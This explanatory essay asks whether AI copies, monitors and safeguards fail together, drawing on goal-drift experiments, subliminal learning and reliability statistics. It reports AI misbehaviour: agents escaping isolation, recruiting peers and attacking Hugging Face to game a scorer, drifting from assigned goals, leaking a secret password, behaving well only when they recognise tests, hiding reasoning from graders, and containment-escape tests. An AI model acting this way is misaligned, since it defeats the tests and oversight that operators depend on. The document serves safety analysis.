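If the failures of Dung and Mai's ten safeguards, each with probability 0.1, were linked in this way with ρ = 0.55, the chance of all ten failing together would be about 0.0026, which is 26 million times the 10^-10 that independence gives. Nobody has measured ρ for real safeguards, so this is only an illustration. The researchers tested the formula on common mistakes, and a good fit there doesn't show that U follows a normal distribution at the extremes, where one-in-a-billion failures would come from. The 10^-11 % in the table is therefore no more trustworthy than any other tiny product of probabilities.

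### A million steps without an error

The best evidence for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025), in which a language model solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. For each move, the system made fresh calls to the model, gave it the current position and the strategy, and collected answers until one move was a set number of votes ahead of any other. The system made every move correctly.

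A standard result about races explains how this is possible. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers name the same wrong move, the right move gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If the model is right 99.8% of the time and k is 3, the vote fails at a given step with probability 8 × 10^-9, and the chance of any failure over the whole puzzle is under 1%. Without voting, the model would almost certainly make an error within the first few thousand moves.

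This calculation multiplies small probabilities, and it worked here. But voting helps only where the model is usually right, so the successful run is good evidence that the puzzle had almost no positions, if any, where the model was usually wrong.

The puzzle suits voting for several reasons. Every step has one correct move, and the model had the rule for finding it, so its errors were mostly slips that a second attempt would not repeat. Each call also started afresh from a short description of the position, so earlier confusion did not carry over. Nightly resets give the pension fund's copies the same advantage. The estimation questions suit voting poorly because nearly all of the error was the same each time the model answered.

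### Repeated checkers

Many tasks have no single right answer, but copies of a model can still vote on whether a proposed answer is acceptable. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), Watts and Sokol have one model write an answer and several checkers vote on it. If too few approve, the first model tries again.

They tried this on a maths problem that GPT-4o-mini usually solved, until a user insisted on a wrong answer. It then gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. With six checkers, the failure rate fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost. In a second test, an older model revealed a password that it had been told to keep secret in 22% of its replies, and checking reduced this to 3.2%. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its predicted failure rates match a threshold of three.)

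Watts and Sokol also estimated the cost of reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion on the maths problem. Their simpler method, which treats all bad answers as equally likely to fool a checker, puts it at about 50 times the cost of an unchecked answer. When they allowed some bad answers to be more convincing than others, the estimate rose to about 109 times. Both figures are extrapolations, and the actual tests ended after a thousand accepted answers each.

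Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate falls exponentially with cost if the answer that checkers are most likely to approve is a safe one. Without that condition, adding checkers can raise the failure rate. Suppose each checker approves a subtly wrong answer 80% of the time and the best right answer 70% of the time. If 75 of 100 checkers must approve, the wrong answer passes about 91% of the time and the right one about 16%. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when the number of possible answers is enormous. It held in their tests, but each test used a single prompt.

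The requirement that mistakes be independent is easier to meet when checking is much simpler than doing the work, such as looking for a password in a reply. It is harder to meet for arguments about values, where the checkers may share the flaw that misled the first copy of the model.

### Mistakes are not changes of values

All these experiments measured mistakes on tasks. Like the failures on long tasks, these mistakes are not a sign of changed goals. A copy whose values had drifted might still answer factual questions well, so its test score might not reveal the drift.

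The pension fund therefore can't use the correlation of 0.55 from medical questions, or 0.906 from repeated estimates, as the correlation between two copies' chances of value drift. The true figure could be higher or lower, and finding it would require experiments in which copies actually drift.

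## Does value drift strike AI copies separately or together?

An AI agent that drifts in 10% of test runs may do so at random, or it may drift every time it reads a particular kind of news. If three copies vote and each drifts at random, independently of the others, the majority goes wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three read the same news and whether they drift depends only on that news, the majority goes wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single copy would. Each copy's drift rate is 10% in both cases, so an operator can't use it to tell which case applies.

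Several research groups have made AI systems drift on purpose, and their results give some idea of how much of the drift is shared.

### Drift in the trading simulation

Arike and colleagues ran each agent in their stock-market simulation with 20 random seeds, which varied the emails and news articles it received. Their main drift score measures how far pressure lowers the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

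When the goal was profit and the messages argued for lower emissions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had average drift scores above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, so at least 17 of the 20 runs must have scored above 0.5. A vote among those copies would have backed the wrong goal. The two smaller models averaged between 0.5 and 0.6, which could mean that every run drifted about halfway or that half the runs drifted completely. The case for voting depends on which of these happened.

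These high scores came from a prompt that simply stated the goal. When the prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal", drift under this kind of pressure nearly disappeared. The pension fund would presumably give all forty copies the same prompt, so one careless sentence could leave all of them vulnerable to drift. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. Developers train models to value these things, and every copy of a model has the same training.

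An agent's own history also affected how much it drifted. In a different test, agents pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to go back to cutting emissions. They drifted more when the profit phase lasted longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that agents were repeating the pattern of their earlier actions. If so, copies with different histories might drift at different times, but forty copies that have all spent years chasing returns would have formed the same habit.

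Menon and colleagues come closest to testing a shared cause of drift. They had seven newer models and model variants continue from the record of one GPT-4o mini run that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. So one bad record could make models from different companies drift, although none of them had drifted under the same pressure when they started afresh. Most of the models also varied a good deal from run to run, so some of the drift was random.

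The mix of shared and random drift depends on the model and the job. When Menon and colleagues changed an agent's instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered from a record of earlier drift much better than they had as traders. An operator therefore can't assume that a correlation measured in one job will hold in another.

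*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a constraint to follow while building software. The agents broke it much more readily when a conflict between values ran in one direction than in the other. The paper names three likely factors: how well the constraint fits the model's values, pressure from the environment, and the context the agent has accumulated. Copies of one model have the same values, and they face the same pressure if they read the same messages. Only the accumulated context differs between copies, and resetting them erases it.

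These experiments are relevant to the assumption that copies with different experience drift independently, but they don't test it. The messages in every trading run pushed in the same direction, so the simulation included a shared cause of drift. Both trading studies report average scores for agents that worked alone, and both gave agents their goals as instructions. Goals that a model acquires in training may be more stable, or may fail in different ways.

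### The consistent and random parts of AI error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They had models answer each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around it. Averaging more answers reduces only the variance, as with Fortuna and Bertalanič's numerical estimates. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of hard science questions.

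Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their error. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest ones were often more erratic. The researchers predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

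If value drift follows the same pattern, redundancy should help, since erratic copies seldom make the same mistake together. But Fortuna and Bertalanič found that most of the error was common to all of a model's answers, so how much error is shared seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

The random share of a model's errors is also a poor measure of how bad the consistent part is. If a model's bias stays the same while its variance doubles, the random share rises, but a large group of copies is no safer than before. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to matter most when developers train a model towards the wrong objective. A more capable model would pursue that objective more accurately, and so would all its copies.

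Averaging also isn't always possible. Somebody can combine 32 answers to an exam question, but an agent that has sold the fund's shares can't go back and try again.

The study's evidence is about repeated runs of one fixed model, so it doesn't show whether separately trained models would err together. A flaw that arose by chance in training counts as bias here because it affects every run, but a separately trained model might not have it. The study also measured mistakes, mostly on tasks with a known right answer. Its closest test of values was a safety question about being disconnected, which Claude Sonnet 4 answered differently almost every time. That is some evidence that what a model expresses about itself varies randomly, though what an agent does could be more consistent than what it writes.

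### Preferences that pass through numbers

Copies may also drift together because one of them influences the others. Keeping them from communicating may not prevent this, because Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a preference can pass from one model to another through data unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before, although it never saw the teacher's instruction.

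The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote a million number sequences, and two students trained on them. The student that started from the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student named cats in only a few per cent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

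Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, worked out which kinds of common ancestry matter when one model passes a preference to another. They used families of small models that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They trained student models on numbers generated by a model that preferred a particular animal, and counted a run as a clear transfer if the student's preference for that animal exceeded that of every control student, whose numbers came from a model without the preference.

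| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Some preference still transfers between quite different models, but much less. Similarly, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that a pattern of internal activity associated with a trait in one variant of a model helps to predict the number sequences of another variant in the same family, but not those of models in other families.

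Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. They found it when they fine-tuned a small add-on to the model's weights (LoRA), but not when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50% of answers when its system prompt was the same as in training. Without a system prompt, it did so in at most 13%, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after fine-tuning all the weights of a much smaller model. Both results can be right if the effect depends on the model and the training settings. In that case, an operator can't rule it out without testing its own system.

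For the pension fund, the risk comes from retraining. If the developer trains the next version on text that the copies wrote, a preference that arose in one copy could spread to the rest, even if a filter removes every mention of it. Transfer is strongest between copies of the same model, as all forty are. A monitor from another company would be less exposed to hidden signals in numbers, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits crossed between model families through ordinary language, which is most of what the copies write.

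So copies that never exchange a message can still influence one another. But a liking for cats is very different from a goal that an agent acts on, and these experiments don't show how often a harmful preference would arise in the first copy.

### Narrow training, broad changes

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, can affect all copies without any copy influencing another. The developer gives them all the same training, so if that training has an unexpected side effect, every copy starts work with it.

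An operator who repeats training on the same data may get little diversity from chance differences between runs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule for one narrow task to see whether some runs would learn it equally well without the broader damage. They found no such run, though their search may have missed one.

The damage was also much worse on some test questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues could predict the scores on individual questions from the model's internal activity *before* the narrow training. If weak points already exist in the original model, copies that share it will tend to go wrong on the same questions, even if the developer fine-tunes each one separately. Eckhardt and Lee described the same kind of dependence between separately written programs. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how strong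 this dependence is between copies, or whether copies trained on different narrow tasks would share it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files within days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

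ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible exercises began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Agents recognised that this was outside their task and unethical, but reasoned that it would help the group's research, and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

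Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A vote among them on whether to go ahead would have passed easily. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about five would have joined.

Shared dispositions are part of the explanation. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings, dates the start of the behaviour to more than two months before the attack. One researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may have made them more likely to accept requests from one another.

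The agents also had circumstances in common. They faced the same scorer, and many had impossible tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models ran with reduced safeguards. It claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If that is right, a single decision about how to run the tests removed a protection from every agent at once.

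Influence between agents best explains the timing. Hundreds of agents turned to the attack after one posted a promising method and another confirmed that it worked. A single agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents recruited others, occasionally under heavy pressure, for experiments that risked failing their own tasks.

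METR's evidence can't cleanly separate the agents' influence on each other from a disposition they shared, because the transcripts covered only agents that had used the message board. Comparing them with agents that had equally impossible tasks but never found the board would show how much the messages mattered. Influence seems to explain why so many agents acted at the same time, and a shared disposition is the most likely reason so few refused.

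The investigation itself faced the problem of using similar models to check one another. There was too much material for people to read, so METR had it analysed by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had supplied about 5% of the agents. The investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive. They noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out. An institution that has copies of a model supervise other copies should expect some of the same leniency.

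### Was it value drift?

The agents clearly departed from the goals their developer intended, and OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. The incident counts as value drift if the term covers any departure from intended goals. It is less clear whether the agents' goals changed during the incident. They were trying to get a passing score from the beginning, and many were looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board. If their goals did not change, training had already given them the wrong goal, and they found new ways to pursue it on the board.

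The best evidence that agents' goals changed during the incident is that some started out trying to pass their own tests and ended up risking failure to help a group of strangers. But recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and many agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a solution they shouldn't have seen. An agent in either position had little to lose, and may have helped others for that reason rather than because its goal had changed.

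The distinction matters less for the redundancy argument than it may seem, because the agents' misconduct was plainly not independent. They told one another what they were doing, and most of those who heard joined in. The incident shows that isolation can fail and that many copies can then go wrong together. It was a single event under unusual conditions, so it can't show how often this would happen or how copies would behave if they stayed isolated.

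### Counting copies that drift together

None of these studies measures how often the goals of several copies change at the same time. An experiment could test this by starting with forty copies of one model that all have the same goal. Each copy would receive its own news, emails and trades for a simulated year. Every month, the researchers would clone each copy and give the clones the same test, in which profit and emissions conflict. Testing clones would keep the test out of the original copies' experience.

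The researchers would record which copies had drifted and in what direction. Direction matters because ten copies that drift towards ten different goals are unlikely to win a vote, while twenty-one that drift towards the same goal would control the vote.

They would also need to repeat the whole experiment with many groups of forty. Write q for the share of copies that have drifted, and r for the share of pairs in which both have, each averaged over all the groups. Rearranging the formula for the joint failure probability of two safeguards gives the correlation between two copies:

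(r − q²) / (q(1 − q)).

If 10% of copies drift, and they drift independently, both members of a pair will drift 1% of the time. If both drift 5% of the time instead, the correlation is 0.04/0.09, or about 0.44. This correlation can't be measured from a single group. If all forty copies in a group drift, both members of every pair drift, which is also what would happen if the copies were independent and each had a 100% chance of drifting. For the same reason, the 90% participation in the Hugging Face attack doesn't yield a correlation on its own.

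Changing one condition at a time would show where the dependence comes from. In some groups, all forty copies could read the same news. In others, the researchers could retrain every copy on the same data, let the copies exchange messages, or mix models from different companies. If correlation stayed low when the copies had different experiences but rose sharply after shared retraining, the pension fund would know to spend its money on checking the retraining data instead of running more copies.

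Researchers could build a small version of this experiment on the simulation code that Menon and colleagues have published. They would have to balance the messages so that the simulation didn't push every copy the same way. A harder problem is that most of the newer models barely drifted in 30 steps of the standard test, and researchers can't measure a correlation if almost nothing drifts. They could run the copies for much longer or put them under more pressure. But longer runs cost more, and strong pressure is itself a shared cause, so copies that would drift separately in ordinary use might drift together.

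## How small a failure probability can testing support?

An experiment with groups of forty copies could reveal a strong tendency to drift together. Showing that copies or safeguards almost never fail together is much harder, because the tests have to run long enough for such a rare event to have a fair chance of happening.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a safeguard gets through n independent trials without failing. If its failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly

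p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any higher, the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound. A hundred clean trials support a failure probability of at most 0.03, and 3,000 support 0.001. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

A safeguard must fail less often than claimed to have a good chance of passing the test. One that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without failing, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

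Suppose the pension fund has a filter that blocks manipulative emails and a monitor that checks trades. Each fails about once in 1,000 trials, and the fund multiplies these rates and claims that both fail together about once in a million trials. The fund could check each rate fairly well with 10,000 trials. If the filter failed ten times, for example, its failure probability would probably be between 0.0005 and 0.0018. But to check the joint claim directly, the fund would need about three million trials in which the filter and the monitor face the same attack, with no joint failures.

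Testing the filter and the monitor separately can't replace these trials, because the two failure rates would be the same even if the monitor missed every attack that got past the filter. The fund could collect attacks that got past the filter and try the monitor on those. If the monitor caught 3,000 out of 3,000, its conditional failure probability would be at most about 0.001, and the chain rule would give the one-in-a-million bound. But the filter fails only once in 1,000 trials, so collecting 3,000 failures would take three million trials. Testers save work only if they can produce such attacks deliberately, and those attacks have to resemble the ones that would get past the filter in real use.

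### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what this means for life-critical software. If an aircraft's control program may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure must be at least about 10 billion hours.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
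|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Programmers fix the bugs they find, and Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate from the resulting improvement, using data on six programs. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over its first six fixes. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

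They found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure is only 16 days. The pension fund's developer also retrains its system rarely, about forty times in ten years, but testing a retraining requires training a model and watching how it behaves, which takes far longer than a tenth of a second.

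Redundancy may offer a way around the problem if the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each has a 10^-6 chance of being wrong on each vote. If their failures are independent, the chance that the vote goes wrong in an hour is about 10^-8. Without independence, it could be anywhere between 0 and about 0.01.

Butler and Finelli argued that tests can't establish the independence this calculation needs. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. Someone who tests the programs for 100 years has a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If that person concludes that the programs fail independently, they will calculate a risk of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, more than 300 times too low.

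Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence for programs that fail fairly often, but no feasible experiment can confirm it for programs that almost never fail. Butler and Finelli thought independence was a reasonable assumption for physical faults in computers with separate power supplies, though they said nobody could prove or test it even for those faults.

### What a clean record predicts

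Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. Suppose a program has run for t0 hours without failing, and the assessor knew nothing about its failure rate beforehand. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

t0 / (t0 + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. The assessor would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before the program had a 50% chance of surviving a billion more.

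Fixing bugs during testing has diminishing returns. In tests of one command-and-control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that rarely cause failures remain. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

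Extremely reliable software does exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention US telephone switches that reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence came from running a great many switches in service, so nobody could have had it beforehand.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) defends quantifying software reliability and argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with the earlier papers, which accept that testing can establish moderate reliability. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s took a similar middle course. Under them, analysts could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further safety had to come from other protections.

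Standards for other industries also avoid relying on very low failure probabilities. The committee that wrote the aviation software guidelines set no numerical limit on errors because it didn't trust any method of estimating them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that it is hard to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

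### Proof and operating history

A proof covers every input its assumptions allow, including those that nobody would think to test. But Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof may contain a mistake, and that even a correct proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no example at the time. An AI developer would also have the difficult task of formally describing what it means to keep caring about emissions.

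Operating history avoids the mismatch between test and reality. If the pension fund runs forty copies for ten years and none drifts, it has 400 copy-years without drift. If the copies are independent, that supports a drift rate of at most about 0.0075 per copy per year. But if drift comes mainly from retraining that all the copies share, each retraining counts as one trial. The record then contains only forty trials, and the upper bound is about 0.075 per retraining.

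A record made up of earlier versions is also weaker evidence about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has produced n successful products in a row. An assessor who began with no opinion of the method should give the next product a chance of success of

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten successes, the next product still has about an 8% chance of falling short. This estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Changing the design slowly would strengthen the case, as Downer argued for airliners, but retraining can change a model's behaviour in unplanned ways.

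### Cautious starting beliefs

An assessor who already has reasons to trust a system needs less testing than one who starts with no opinion. Bayesian methods combine this prior belief with the test results, but they give a misleading answer if the belief is overconfident. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore looked for cautious ways to use a claim that an expert isn't certain of.

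The most cautious reading is easy to calculate. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the fund's monitor fails at most once in 100,000 trials, and has nothing to say about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, the monitor then fails every time. The probability that it fails on the next trial is at most

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1,

or just over 1%. The expert's doubt accounts for nearly all of this, just as argument failure does for a safety report with a tiny estimate.

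Testing quickly rules out the worst possibilities, since a monitor that always failed would fail its first trial. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the monitor never fails, but doesn't know how often it would fail otherwise. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate that would add most to the risk on the next trial is about 1 in 1,000, because a monitor with a much higher rate would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower rate would be unlikely to fail next time. The chance of failure on the next trial is then at most about 4 in a million. An assessor who started with no opinion about the failure rate would put that chance at about 1 in 1,000.

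Most of that improvement comes from the 99% belief, which needs its own evidence. If the only evidence is the developer's record, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) reaches 99% only after 98 earlier monitors have all turned out to be perfect.

Confidence that a component never fails can also justify multiplying. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby considered systems with a complex channel and a second one so simple that it may be perfect. The fund might add a short program that blocks all purchases of shares in coal companies on a fixed list. If the monitor fails to stop such a purchase with probability 0.001, and the program has a 1% chance of containing any fault, both fail with probability at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Whether the program has a fault doesn't depend on the input, so an input that is hard for the monitor doesn't make a fault in the program more likely. *Littlewood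 and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* praises the method because any engineer can do the final calculation.

The assessor's doubts about the two probabilities may still be linked. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer misunderstood what the fund wants, and the program is faulty only if that happened. Suppose also that the monitor fails 5% of the time if the developer misunderstood, and 0.05% of the time otherwise. The monitor's overall failure probability is still about 0.001, but the joint failure probability could be as high as 0.0005, which is fifty times the product of the two separate failure probabilities.

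### When a second argument helps

A safety argument can have a backup as well. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) considers an assessor who wants to know whether a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One argument is that the system passed all 4,602 of its tests, which would give 99% confidence if the assessor started with no opinion and the tests were flawless. The other is a proof that the program meets its specification.

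The tests are misleading if the "oracle", which decides whether each result was correct, misses failures, and the proof is misleading if the specification is wrong. These errors are likely to occur together because whoever builds the oracle probably relies on the specification.

In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the assessor thinks that the oracle and the specification each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and that there is a 10% chance that both are. If the errors were independent, the chance of both being wrong would be 4%. The assessor's remaining doubt about the safety claim is 0.12 with the proof alone, 0.074 with the tests alone, and 0.062 with both. Multiplying the doubts for the proof alone and the tests alone would give 0.009.

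Another of the paper's examples is more encouraging. The doubt falls from 0.12 with either argument alone to 0.045 with both. But although the paper's text describes the association between errors in the oracle and errors in the specification as positive, its figures make the two less likely to be wrong together than if they were independent. With a positive association of equal strength, the paper's formula gives a doubt of about 0.09. The benefit of the second argument therefore depends heavily on how the two kinds of error are related.

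Littlewood and Wright also found that good test results can reduce confidence. In one case, an assessor was 99.6% confident in a system before seeing it pass 17,921 tests without failing, and only 66.8% confident afterwards. A record that long might mean either that the system is excellent or that the oracle can't recognise a failure. This assessor also saw a bad oracle as a reason to suspect the specification, and therefore the system.

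A successful proof can also lower confidence. In another case, confidence fell from 99.96% with the tests alone to 96.7% once the proof was added, even though the proof would have raised confidence without the tests. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether real experts have beliefs that would lead to such results, and some of their numbers look unrealistic. But the possibility that a perfect record reflects bad tests is serious for AI.

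### Tests that an AI system can recognise

An AI system may pass a test because it has recognised the test and behaves differently when it thinks nobody is checking. Suppose the pension fund's system recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 30,000 of three million clean tests could then have revealed a problem, so the upper bound on the failure probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the system might recognise every test, the clean record gives no bound.

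OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds for blocking work when they do. This is sensible, but it requires a reliable way to detect recognition, and a model that recognised tests without revealing it would make the measured rate of recognition too low.

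Tests also have to resemble later use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave some employees access to a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that had not appeared in its earlier tests. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. It concluded that tests should match real use in the mix and length of tasks. For value drift, length may matter most. If a copy drifts only after six months of experience, the drift would not show up in even a million one-day tests.

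Developers can run thousands of AI agents at once, which helps them test for failures that appear quickly. They can't so easily speed up a process that needs months of accumulated experience, and after each retraining they have to reassess whether the old results still apply.

### Safety cases for AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and AI developers are now trying to adopt them.

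In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a small part of a safety case arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the overall claim. They got this figure both by multiplying the seven probabilities, which assumes independence, and by adding the seven doubts of about 0.7%, which does not.

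Dependence between components does little harm here, because the argument fails if any one of them does. Dependence matters more if the developer adds a second argument for the same claim and wants to multiply the doubts about the two arguments together. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments might raise confidence, but leave open whether any practical method can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks would require.

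They also propose having language models act as the experts who estimate the probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but Fortuna and Bertalanič's results suggest that agreement among the models would be weak evidence that the estimates were right.

In its September guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines combine training for good behaviour with containment and monitoring, and address one way training and monitoring could fail together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI advises against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A grader that penalised suspicious reasoning could train the model to hide it, and the monitor would then miss the cases in which training had gone wrong.

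OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection and says the company relies on different ones at different stages. During training, when it is less sure of a model's goals, it depends more on containment and monitoring. An estimate that fully credited every layer at every stage would therefore be too optimistic. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of their containment. This is the right kind of test for a multiplied estimate because it measures how well containment works once a model is already trying to escape. It may still underestimate the danger if a misaligned model would try harder, or in a different way, than one told to escape.

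### The evidence for each link

Suppose the pension fund claims that the risk of harm from value drift is one in a million per year. It gets this figure by multiplying a 0.01 chance that the system drifts, a 0.01 chance that the monitor misses the drift, and a 0.01 chance that the human auditors miss it too. By the chain rule, the multiplication is valid only if the monitor's figure is its miss rate for systems that have drifted, and the auditors' figure is their miss rate for drifted systems that the monitor has missed.

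By the rule of 3/n, an assessor would want about 300 clean trials for each link:

| Link | Trials needed | Simulated years to find the cases naturally |
|---|---|---|
| The system drifts | 300 systems, none of which drifts | 300 |
| The monitor misses the drift | 300 drifted systems, all caught | 30,000 |
| The auditors miss it too | 300 drifted systems that the monitor missed, all caught | 3,000,000 |

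The right-hand column assumes that the claimed rates of drift and of misses by the monitor are correct. Its last entry is three million, which is also the number of trials that a direct test of the whole claim would need.

To test the drift rate, the fund needs 300 separately retrained systems, each with its own year of news, emails and trades. Forty copies of one retrained model might count as little more than one trial. The testers also need a way to recognise drift without relying on the fund's monitor. Otherwise they would record any drift the monitor misses as a clean result, making both the system and the monitor look better than they are.

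To test the monitor, the fund would probably have to make systems drift on purpose. The assessor should ask for cases produced in several ways, because instructing a model to prefer profit might produce drift that is unusually easy to spot. In some cases, the drift should arise from the agent's own experience, as it did in the trading simulations.

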